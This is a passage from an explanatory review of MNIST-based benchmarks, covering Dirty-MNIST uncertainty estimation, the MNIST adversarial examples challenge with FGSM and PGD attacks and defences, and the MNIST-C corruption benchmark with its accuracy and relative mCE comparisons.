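| LeNet | 2.2% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.1% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18, regularised | 2.3% | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Softmax entropy separates clothing from ambiguous digits poorly in all three networks. Feature density, which was meant to improve on entropy, separates them almost perfectly in the ResNet but does worse than entropy in LeNet. Calibration error does not reveal this difference, since it is nearly equal across the three networks and slightly higher in the ResNet than in the other two.

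Someone who tested feature density only on LeNet, the usual small network for digits, would have rejected a method that works very well on another network with the same data. The choice of baseline network can therefore affect which methods look good, and a ranking based only on LeNet may not hold for other networks. This is another reason for caution about the 2019 comparison, whose MNIST results came only from LeNet. However, the failure on LeNet here concerns only feature density. The table has no LeNet ensemble, whose mutual information might have done better.

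The table also doesn't show which property of the ResNet matters, because it differs from LeNet in depth and size as well as regularisation. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on photographs, training networks on CIFAR-10 and using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of feature density from 96.1% to 97.9% in a wide ResNet, and from 89.3% to 89.6% in VGG-16. Architecture therefore mattered more than normalisation, and they suggest that the residual connections may be responsible.

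### Clothing is an easy test

A coat or a bag fills much more of the frame than a pen stroke, so counting the dark and light pixels would probably separate many of these pictures from digits. An AUROC of 99.9% on such images is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect subtler differences. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, DDU reached an AUROC of only 59.4% at detecting images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes. That was still better than softmax entropy, at 50.7%, and the mutual information of three networks, at 55.5%.

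Mukhoti and colleagues also used the digits in a harder test, active learning, in which a network starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly picks others for a person to label. It should pick unfamiliar digits, from which it can learn, and avoid ambiguous ones. The researchers started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time from a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous images. Using feature density to pick images, the ResNet reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while with softmax entropy its accuracy never rose much above 50%. An ensemble's mutual information also worked well, but its total entropy did worse.

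The differences were smaller on a pool of clean digits, where the ResNet needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy with feature density and 245 with softmax entropy. A pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clean one is extreme, so the differences on most real collections would probably fall between those on the two pools.

### Do people find the blended digits ambiguous?

The labels of Ambiguous-MNIST come from other neural networks, so they may not match what people see. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, checked about 2,500 of the images with paid online workers. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

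The workers disagreed on 80.5% of the images. Their most common answer differed from the networks' top label for about 33% of the sample, compared with about 3% in a similar sample of ordinary MNIST. Both samples deliberately included many hard images, so these percentages do not apply to the full sets. Some mismatches are also expected for images balanced between two digits, because a small difference in the probabilities can change which digit ranks first.

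Near ties do not explain all the differences between the networks' labels and the workers' answers, though. Pavlovic and colleagues trained a LeNet on the networks' labels and tested it on images about which the workers were unanimous. Its accuracy was 89.6% against the networks' labels but 77.7% against the workers' answers, so the two must differ on at least 11.9% of these images. On images about which the workers disagreed, the figures were 88.0% and 56.3%. The LeNet's confidence also had almost no relation to how unsure people were.

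This weakens the Dirty-MNIST calibration results. A calibration error of about 2% shows that a network's probabilities fit the test labels, half of which were drawn from other networks, but not that the network's predictions are uncertain for the digits that people find ambiguous.

Pavlovic and colleagues also found 1,392 exact duplicates among 12,000 ambiguous images, and some images appeared in both the training and test sets. Test images that also appear in training will have familiar features, which may slightly inflate a density method's results. There may also be fewer distinct images than the reported totals suggest. Mukhoti and colleagues report 60,000 ambiguous images for training and 10,000 for testing, while *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) reports 60,000 for each. Ten labels for each of 12,000 images would produce the larger total of 120,000.

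### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reported that the two estimates affect each other, although ensembles separated them best. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on photographs. For the twelve methods to which the entropy formula applies, they ranked the ImageNet images by each half of the formula. The two rankings were similar for every method, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

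De Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone does not prove failure. If ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training data, correct estimates of the two uncertainties should rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues had considered this, and a related calculation found that the unavoidable correlation was at most 0.45.

De Jong and colleagues avoid the problem by changing one uncertainty at a time. They vary the amount of training data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and shuffle some of the labels, which should affect mainly aleatoric uncertainty. No method fully passed both tests on data that included Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deep ensembles with the entropy formula did best, but their aleatoric estimates still changed with the amount of data. An ensemble trained on ImageNet isolated epistemic uncertainty but again failed to isolate aleatoric uncertainty.

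Mukhoti and colleagues had run a similar check on Dirty-MNIST. As they increased the training data from 1% to 10%, an ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.048 to 0.029, as it should. The average softmax entropy of their ResNet fell from 0.74 to 0.66 and then rose to 0.83. This entropy should not change, and they describe it as roughly constant, but it was not very steady.

Later work supports DDU's use of a separate measure for each type of uncertainty more than it supports DDU's results. Mucsányi and colleagues paired a plain network's softmax with a measure based on distances between features, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.15. But DDU itself came last among the methods they tested at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The unfamiliar images were blurred or otherwise damaged photographs of the usual objects, so the task differed from telling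 clothes from digits. The best method had also trained on damage of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that predict named concepts before giving an answer. Their epistemic uncertainty was higher on mistakes, while their aleatoric uncertainty was not. But the aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only where the data included labels from several people, which Ambiguous-MNIST originally lacked.

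Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the same terms to mean different things. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that no definition is universally accepted, and released 13 partly artificial datasets for which the correct uncertainties can be calculated. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares how well methods identify avoidable error and detect unfamiliar images, and finds that different methods do best on the two tasks. A high AUROC on Fashion-MNIST is therefore evidence that a network can detect images of clothing, but only indirect evidence of how much it would gain from training on more digits.

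### Dirty-MNIST on small and analog hardware

Engineers who adapt Bayesian networks to cheap hardware now use Dirty-MNIST as a check. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, includes it in a dissertation on embedded processors and analog computing. SVI's repeated passes are too slow for a small device, so Klein replaces them with one pass that carries a mean and a variance for every unit. For the weighted sum in the first layer, with fixed pixels xᵢ and independent bell curves for the weights, these are

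mean = Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ, variance = Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ²

leaving out the bias. After each non-linear step, the method treats the result as another bell curve with the same mean and variance. This is an approximation, but on ARM processors it ran several orders of magnitude faster than a straightforward SVI implementation. Klein also describes an optical device that uses natural fluctuations in light to supply the random numbers that sampling requires.

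*Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) applies the one-pass method to Dirty-MNIST with an MLP of 100 hidden units, LeNet-5 and ResNet-18. It describes SVI training on ImageNet as still too computationally demanding to be practical, which helps explain why researchers still use digits.

*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), whose networks store weights at lower precision, calls Dirty-MNIST the "primary community standard" for testing both kinds of uncertainty. The paper's aleatoric test checks only whether blended digits get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary ones, so it does not depend on the disputed labels. Pavlovic and colleagues' data support that comparison. On average, 42% of workers were unsure at least once about a blended digit, compared with 14% for an ordinary one.

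## Worst-case pixel changes: the MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge

In a worst-case test, an attacker searches for the small change to an image that most harms a particular network's prediction. In the tests so far, researchers rotated, blended or replaced digits without regard to the network they were testing. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that such worst-case changes exist for many image classifiers, including the best neural networks of the time. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a person may be unable to tell it from the original. Networks often misclassify the same adversarial example even if they have different designs or learned from different parts of the training data.

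### Small changes that add up

One early guess was that neural networks are vulnerable because they are so strongly non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks behave too much like plain weighted sums. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by

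ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the total rises by 3.92. That is enough to take a two-class classifier from even odds to 98% confidence. (The sum ignores the fact that a blank pixel cannot become any darker or lighter than the scale allows.) Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, their typical effect is only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.14.

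For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how fast the loss L rises as each pixel changes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s versus 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a variant of the MLP, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

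Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the network on ordinary and altered digits together, making new altered digits as the weights changed. This method, called adversarial training, cut the error on altered digits to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error between 86% and 91%. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, reducing a larger maxout network's test error from 1.14% to 0.78%.

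### Training against a stronger attack

FGSM takes one step, calculated as if the loss kept rising in a straight line, so a network can learn to resist that step without resisting others. Aleksander Madry and four colleagues at MIT describe an extreme case in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. After training against FGSM with ε = 0.3, one of their networks classified 99.9% of FGSM-altered digits correctly, but only 92.9% of ordinary digits and none of the digits altered by a stronger attack. The network had overfitted to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces.

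The MIT team wrote the aim of adversarial training as two nested problems:

min_θ (1/N) Σₙ max_δ L(θ, xₙ + δ, yₙ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The inner problem is to find the change δ that makes the loss on a digit as large as possible. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep even this largest loss small. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows on MNIST:

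1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any pixel that is now more than 0.3 from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 40 moves.

The training program then updates the weights using the altered digit instead of the original. Each update needs 40 gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly 41 times as much computation as usual.

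Gradient steps can get stuck at a change that is bad for the network but not the worst one. To see how much this mattered, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different changes, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The paper's main network had convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack. PGD training lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits slightly, to 98.8%, and raised its accuracy under FGSM to 95.6%. The strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 starting points, reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 89.3%. Much smaller networks could learn ordinary digits well, but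 when trained against PGD they ended up giving the same answer for every image.

### Four years of open attacks

Many defences had looked strong until someone tried a better attack. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore invited other researchers to attack one of the team's networks. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the team published the network's accuracy on the best submissions.

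At first the team released the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. It also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which would have exposed any later substitution. Without the weights, entrants had to develop their attacks on other networks and hope the attacks would transfer. The best of these attacks left the network with 92.76% accuracy. In October 2017 the team released the weights and started a second leaderboard for attacks that used them. The table lists some of that leaderboard's entries.

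| Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starting points | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

The first three rows are the team's own entries. In almost four years, other researchers found successful changes for only 162 more digits than the team's best attack had. No attack had lowered accuracy below 88.00% when the challenge closed to new entries in May 2022. The true worst-case accuracy could still be lower, because attacks can miss harmful changes and only a proof can rule them out. But the challenge is good evidence that the network's resistance at ε = 0.3 was real, and it supports the team's conjecture about PGD.

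The same training worked much less well on photographs. The team's best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly and 45.8% under attack, although the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What a threshold does

As the first section explained, rounding every pixel to black or white undoes most small changes to a digit. A blank pixel at 0.05 that an attacker raises by 0.3 reaches 0.35, and an ink pixel at 0.95 can fall only to 0.65. Rounding at 0.5 restores both. In general, a pixel with value x is safe if

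|x − 0.5| > ε

At ε = 0.3, the pixels at risk are those with values between 0.2 and 0.8. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. By these figures, about 7.5% of pixels, or 59 per image, are at risk at ε = 0.3, slightly more than the 6% in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. At ε = 0.4, about 10% are at risk, or 78 per image.

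At ε = 0.5 the protection disappears. An attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns all the digits into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than about a tenth of the time. The MIT team used this argument against another group's claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That group had tested its network only with FGSM, which evidently did not find this attack.

The MIT team also looked at the weights of their robust networks and found that adversarial training had produced thresholds of its own. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, the network used only three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter ignores a pixel's neighbours and computes

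ReLU(αx − β)

with constants α and β. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, for example, the output for a blank pixel is 0 before an attack and still 0 after one that raises the pixel to 0.3.

A threshold that exactly fits one value of ε should fail soon after the attacker exceeds that value. With ε = 0.4, all of the roughly 640 blank pixels in a digit could get past the threshold in the example. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) trained networks of the MIT design with different limits and measured their accuracy under PGD.

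| Limit in training | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The network trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel lost nearly all its accuracy when the attacker's limit rose to 0.4. The MIT team had seen a similar drop and suggested that the learned thresholds caused it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more smoothly.

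The thresholds explain only part of the network's robustness. When the MIT team built the same features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test digit, possibly because the ReLU protects only the blank pixels. In the example above, an ink pixel at 1 gives an output of 0.7, which an attacker can reduce to 0.4, and the later layers must be robust to that change. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that networks with a fixed first layer of two such thresholds, at ε and 1 − ε, needed far fewer training digits to become robust. Thresholds therefore seem to make adversarial training easier, but not to replace it.

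### Limits other than 0.3 per pixel

The challenge used the l-infinity norm, which limits how much any one pixel can change but allows all of them to change. An attack could instead be limited by the l0 norm, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, or by the l2 norm. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it allows a few large changes or many small ones.

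Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks under all three norms, with limits of 0.3 for l-infinity, 1.5 for l2 and 12 pixels for l0. The table gives the accuracy that remains after the best attack on each digit. ABS and Binary ABS are Schott and colleagues' own classifiers.

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
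| Convolutional network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| MIT network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The MIT network is the best of the six under l-infinity and the worst under l0. Under l0, changing four pixels was enough to fool it on a typical digit, compared with nine for the plain network. A threshold doesn't protect against l0 changes, because a pixel that goes from 0 to 1 crosses any threshold.

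Rounding can even help an attacker under l2. To flip a blank pixel to ink, the attacker has to raise it only to 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the total squared change instead of 1. The limit of 1.5 allows a total squared change of 2.25, enough to flip nine pixels if the classifier rounds them but only two if the attacker has to raise them all the way. This probably explains why the rounding network did slightly worse than the plain one.

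Under l-infinity attacks limited to ε = 0.3, rounding alone gave 64% accuracy, well below the MIT network's 88%. But for both networks, attacks needed an ε of about 0.34 to cause errors on half the digits, so Schott and colleagues describe the MIT defence as not much better than rounding. The accuracy gap is partly due to the choice of limit. They point out that 0.3 favours the MIT network, because its designers trained it for that value, and that 0.35 would have favoured Binary ABS.

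The MIT team originally overestimated their network's robustness under l2. Their PGD attack needed l2 changes of more than 5 on a typical digit, while an attack that uses only the network's predictions needed 1.4. When a pixel lies below a threshold, a small change to it doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A defence may look strong because it hides the gradient, so Schott and colleagues included several attacks that don't use gradients.

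### Classifying a digit by reconstructing it

ABS stands for "analysis by synthesis". Instead of one network that separates ten classes, Schott and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders, each on the images of a single digit. To classify a new image, the program searches each autoencoder for the code that best reproduces the image, trying 8,000 random codes and then improving the best one by 50 gradient steps. Each search gives a score ℓₖ, which is high if digit k's autoencoder can reproduce the image closely from a plausible code. The probabilities are

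pₖ = (exp(αℓₖ) + η) / Σⱼ (exp(αℓⱼ) + η)

where α is a scaling factor and η a small positive constant. If none of the ten can reproduce the image, the exponentials are tiny compared with η, and every digit gets a probability of about 0.1. The original LeNet-5 had a similar safeguard in its "rubbish" class. Unlike the MIT network, ABS did not classify unrecognisable images with high confidence.

Under l-infinity attacks, ABS kept only 8% accuracy. Binary ABS, which rounds the pixels first, raised this to 77% but lost half its accuracy under l2. None of the six classifiers did well under all three norms. Another advantage of ABS was that the changes that fooled it often made sense to people. They tended to make a digit look halfway between two classes, while the changes that fooled the MIT network were clearly visible but meaningless.

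The search inside ABS makes it hard to compute gradients through the classifier, so these results depend on how well the attacks worked. The team designed an attack for ABS, but ABS has not undergone a test as long and public as the MIT challenge. ABS also runs slowly and scales badly to more classes, and a first attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered photographs.

### When the digit itself changes

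All these scores are computed on the assumption that a change within the limit leaves the digit the same. If a change makes people read a 3 as a 5, a classifier that still answers 3 is wrong, but the usual test counts its answer as correct. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example.

To find such images, they took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved each pixel's value in the test digit towards its value in that image, as far as the limit allowed. For the l0 norm, they copied over only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

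Forty people then labelled the changed images, mixed with ordinary digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

| Limit | Automatic changes that succeeded | Handmade changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| l0, about 25 pixels | 55% | – |

These figures raise a problem for the challenge, because a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most about 74% at ε = 0.3, yet the MIT network scored 88%. An attacker could turn about 26% of the digits into other digits, and the usual scoring would count the classifier's answers on those as wrong. The 74% is based on only 50 handmade examples and has a margin of about 12 points either way, so the conflict at 0.3 is not certain. It is clear at ε = 0.4, where a classifier that agrees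 with people could score at most about 12%, while one network has been proven to score at least 87%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested that network on their handmade examples at 0.4, and its labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its original answer, including on images where that answer should change.

They also measured how often other classifiers gave the new digit on the automatic changes that had succeeded with people.

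| Limit | Undefended network | ABS | Binary ABS | MIT network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| l-infinity, ε = 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| l0, about 25 pixels | 80% | 58% | 47% | 56% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every row. The first row is weak evidence because it covers only about 21 images, and because the undefended network also scored 0% at ε = 0.3 in the group's 2019 paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The other rows cover more images. The group also trained a series of networks with different limits, and those trained with larger limits agreed with people less often. Even a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

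A network can ignore such large changes and still read ordinary digits well, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the way MNIST was prepared. The digits are centred and cleaned up, so the training set contains few borderline images that an overly stable network would misclassify. The training set also contains clues that are hard to disturb but have little to do with a digit's identity. For example, the number of pixels above 0.5 helps to predict an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect it. When the group rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network did.

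### For and against using digits

The 2019 paper by the same group calls MNIST "typically a poor choice" for studying adversarial examples, and especially for studying defences. Its pixels are almost black and white and its classes are well separated, so a defence can exploit features that photographs lack, as the learned thresholds do. PGD training worked far less well on CIFAR-10 than the MNIST result alone would have suggested.

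The group still used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes, and the side effects of strong robustness are hard to study where nobody has achieved it. People can also label digits quickly and consistently, and the MIT network was small enough for its designers to inspect most of its weights. Schott and colleagues add that a method that fails on digits has not solved even the easy case, and they did not consider MNIST solved.

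These arguments are compatible if researchers use the digits to find out how a defence works or fails, and measure its success on other datasets. Excessive invariance, for example, does not depend on near-binary pixels. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph changes the image no more, in the l2 norm, than adding noise that a person would overlook. A classifier whose label stays the same under all changes of that size would therefore give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label.

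Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, compared digits and photographs more directly. They trained a LeNet, a ResNet-50 and a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, without any defence. They enlarged the digits to the size of the photographs so that each design could stay exactly the same, and repeated the training 20 times with matching initial weights. Their measure of robustness was

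R = (1 / (f(0) × 0.3)) ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to 0.3

where f(ε) is the accuracy under an FGSM attack of size ε. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 99% to 33%, for instance, its average is 66% and R is 0.67. Dividing by f(0) keeps the lower ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from counting against it.

The MNIST networks were more robust than the CIFAR-10 networks. To find out why, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit with a photograph in equal parts and trained networks to recognise either the digit or the object in the same blended images. Both the kind of image and the task affected robustness, so near-binary pixels probably don't fully explain the difference.

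Their comparison used only FGSM, which can miss changes that PGD finds, and the same ε may disturb a photograph more than a high-contrast digit. Digits are also robust only relative to photographs. With ordinary training, the MIT team's digit network had 0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3.

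## MNIST-C: fifteen kinds of image corruption

Attacks such as PGD search for the most harmful change to a digit within a small limit. Ordinary damage, such as blur, fog or a stray pen mark, involves no search, but it can change pixels by far more than 0.3. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) introduced a standard test for such damage. They altered the MNIST test digits in 15 ways and published the images so that researchers can test different networks on the same ones. They also tested five networks from research on defences against attacks, and all five did worse on average than a plain convolutional network.

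### Choosing fifteen corruptions from 31

The model for MNIST-C was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions from earlier papers on robustness and image processing, and chose 15 of them by four principles:

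- Non-triviality: the corruption should lower the accuracy of a range of networks.
- Semantic invariance: a person should still read the same digit.
- Realism: the damage could plausibly happen outside a laboratory.
- Breadth: the corruptions should differ from one another, both in how they look and in which networks they affect.

They group the 15 by where such damage might come from.

| Possible source | Corruptions |
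|---|---|
| Camera | shot noise, impulse noise, motion blur, shear, scale, rotation, translation |
| Surroundings | brightness, stripe, fog, glass blur |
| Changes to the digit itself | spatter, dotted line, zigzag, Canny edges |

Shot noise is the random variation that comes from light arriving in discrete particles, while impulse noise turns scattered pixels fully black or white. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels. The stripe corruption swaps black and white in a vertical band through the centre of the image. Spatter covers small areas with blotches, and the dotted lines and zigzags run across the digit at random angles. Canny edges, named after a standard edge-finding program, replaces the pen strokes with their outlines. It fits the realism principle least well, because it is hard to think of a physical accident that would do this.

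MNIST-C has only one severity for each corruption, whereas ImageNet-C has five. Mu and Gilmer chose severities that expose weaknesses in convolutional networks but leave the digits readable. The average error therefore depends partly on these choices, and it does not predict how often a network would fail on real damaged digits. They checked readability themselves by looking at the images. They refer to human-level performance but did not measure it, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label the digits they had altered.

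### The baseline and five other networks

The baseline is a simple convolutional network trained only on clean digits. It classified 99.22% of clean test digits correctly. Mu and Gilmer report a mean accuracy of 91.21% on MNIST-C, but their results table shows that this mean includes the clean digits as a 16th entry. The mean over the 15 corruptions alone is 90.68%, which gives an error rate of 9.32%, about 12 times the rate on clean digits.

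Translation, which moves the digit away from the centre, and Canny edges, which reduces it to an outline, account for 55% of those errors. The baseline's accuracy was 56.33% on translated digits and 67.17% on outlined ones, but averaged 95.1% over the other 13 corruptions. Every digit in MNIST is centred, so the training images included none far from the middle.

Three of the other networks were adversarially trained. Network A in the table below was trained against PGD, like the MIT network. Networks B and C share a design that differs from A's. B was also trained against PGD, and C was trained against changes generated by a second network. The fourth is a capsule network, which groups its units into small vectors, and the fifth is ABS, the classifier that tries to reconstruct each digit. The means in the table include the clean digits, as they do in the paper.

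| Accuracy (%) | A | B | C | Capsule | ABS | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 | 99.39 | 98.99 | 99.22 |
| Shot noise | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 | 98.27 | 97.34 | 98.26 |
| Impulse noise | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 | 85.45 | 97.10 | 95.20 |
| Brightness | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 | 19.67 | 98.08 | 97.32 |
| Fog | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 | 16.31 | 52.14 | 91.68 |
| Stripe | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 | 30.30 | 24.39 | 91.47 |
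| Zigzag | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 | 83.83 | 96.19 | 91.79 |
| Translation | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 | 63.73 | 50.24 | 56.33 |
| Canny edges | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 | 78.47 | 62.81 | 67.17 |
| Mean | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 | 77.60 | 82.46 | 91.21 |

The baseline had the highest mean accuracy by almost nine points, but it came first on only four corruptions: motion blur, rotation, stripe and fog. ABS was best on impulse noise, brightness, dotted lines and zigzags. The capsule network was best on shear, scale, translation and spatter, and network C was best on the remaining three. All three adversarially trained networks beat the baseline on Canny edges by more than 12 points. The baseline's mean was higher because it had only two bad results, while each of the others scored below 70% on at least four corruptions.

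Testing with a single corruption could therefore have been very misleading. On shot noise, for example, the six networks were within about one percentage point of each other.

### Brightness and learned thresholds

Network B's accuracy on brightened digits is 10.36%, about what guessing would give. Mu and Gilmer were not surprised that adversarial training did badly on MNIST-C, since earlier work had found that the MIT network resists attacks by thresholding its input. They do not discuss brightness separately, but the brightness result fits this explanation well. Brightening makes the whole background lighter at once. If the background passes a learned threshold, hundreds of blank pixels that normally have no effect on the network start to contribute to its output.

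Impulse noise reduced the accuracy of the three adversarially trained networks to between 50% and 58%, while ABS kept 97.10%. Schott and colleagues had found a similar contrast under l0 attacks.

Thresholds are probably not the whole explanation, though. The capsule network was not adversarially trained, yet it scored only 19.67% on brightness and even lower on fog. Mu and Gilmer also did not look inside networks B and C for thresholds or test what happens without them.

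These results are consistent with those of the MNIST challenge, because the corruptions in MNIST-C do not keep to the challenge's limit on pixel changes. They show that resisting changes within that limit had not made the networks generally better at reading damaged digits.

### Relative corruption error

A mean accuracy gives every corruption equal weight, even though some are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed to adjust for this by dividing a network's error on each corruption by a baseline's error on the same corruption. They also defined a relative version, which measures how much the error rises from its level on clean images. With one severity per corruption, as in MNIST-C, it is

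relative CE = (E_c − E_0) / (B_c − B_0)

where E_c is the network's error on corruption c, E_0 is its error on clean digits, and B_c and B_0 are the same two errors for the baseline. The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mean corruption error, or relative mCE. The baseline always scores 1, usually written as 100%, and lower is better.

For network B on brightness, the calculation is

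(89.64 − 1.55) / (2.68 − 0.78) = 88.09 / 1.90 ≈ 46

The table compares this term with four of the network's others.

| Corruption | Rise in network B's error (points) | Rise in baseline's error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 88.09 | 1.90 | 46.4 |
| Impulse noise | 42.73 | 4.02 | 10.6 |
| Dotted line | 9.53 | 1.13 | 8.4 |
| Fog | 48.37 | 7.54 | 6.4 |
| Translation | 38.09 | 42.89 | 0.9 |

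The 15 ratios sum to 86.9, which gives a relative mCE of 579%. Brightness accounts for 53% of the sum, and without it the relative mCE would be 289%.

The ratio becomes very large when the baseline's error hardly rises, because the divisor is then close to zero. Dotted lines lowered network B's accuracy by fewer than ten points and fog lowered it by 48, yet dotted lines add more to the score because they barely affected the baseline. The score is also sensitive to small changes in the baseline. If the baseline had misclassified another 100 of the 10,000 brightened digits, network B's score would have fallen from 579% to about 473%.

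This was less of a problem on ImageNet-C, where the baseline was weaker and the task harder. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early convolutional network for photographs, as their baseline. It misclassified 43.5% of clean photographs and more of the corrupted ones, so the divisors were large. Their table of ordinary corruption errors compares six other networks with AlexNet, and no value in it exceeds 134%. The same ratio for network B on brightness would be over 3,300%.

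The order of the networks also depends on the measure. The capsule network has the lowest mean accuracy of the six, but network B has the worst relative mCE, at 579%, followed by the capsule network at 531%, C at 497%, A at 449% and ABS at 234%. Mu and Gilmer write that the two measures give similar results, and the baseline does rank first and ABS second on both. But going by mean accuracy, network B makes 2.4 times as many errors as the baseline, a much smaller gap than its relative mCE suggests.

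### Training on the other corruptions

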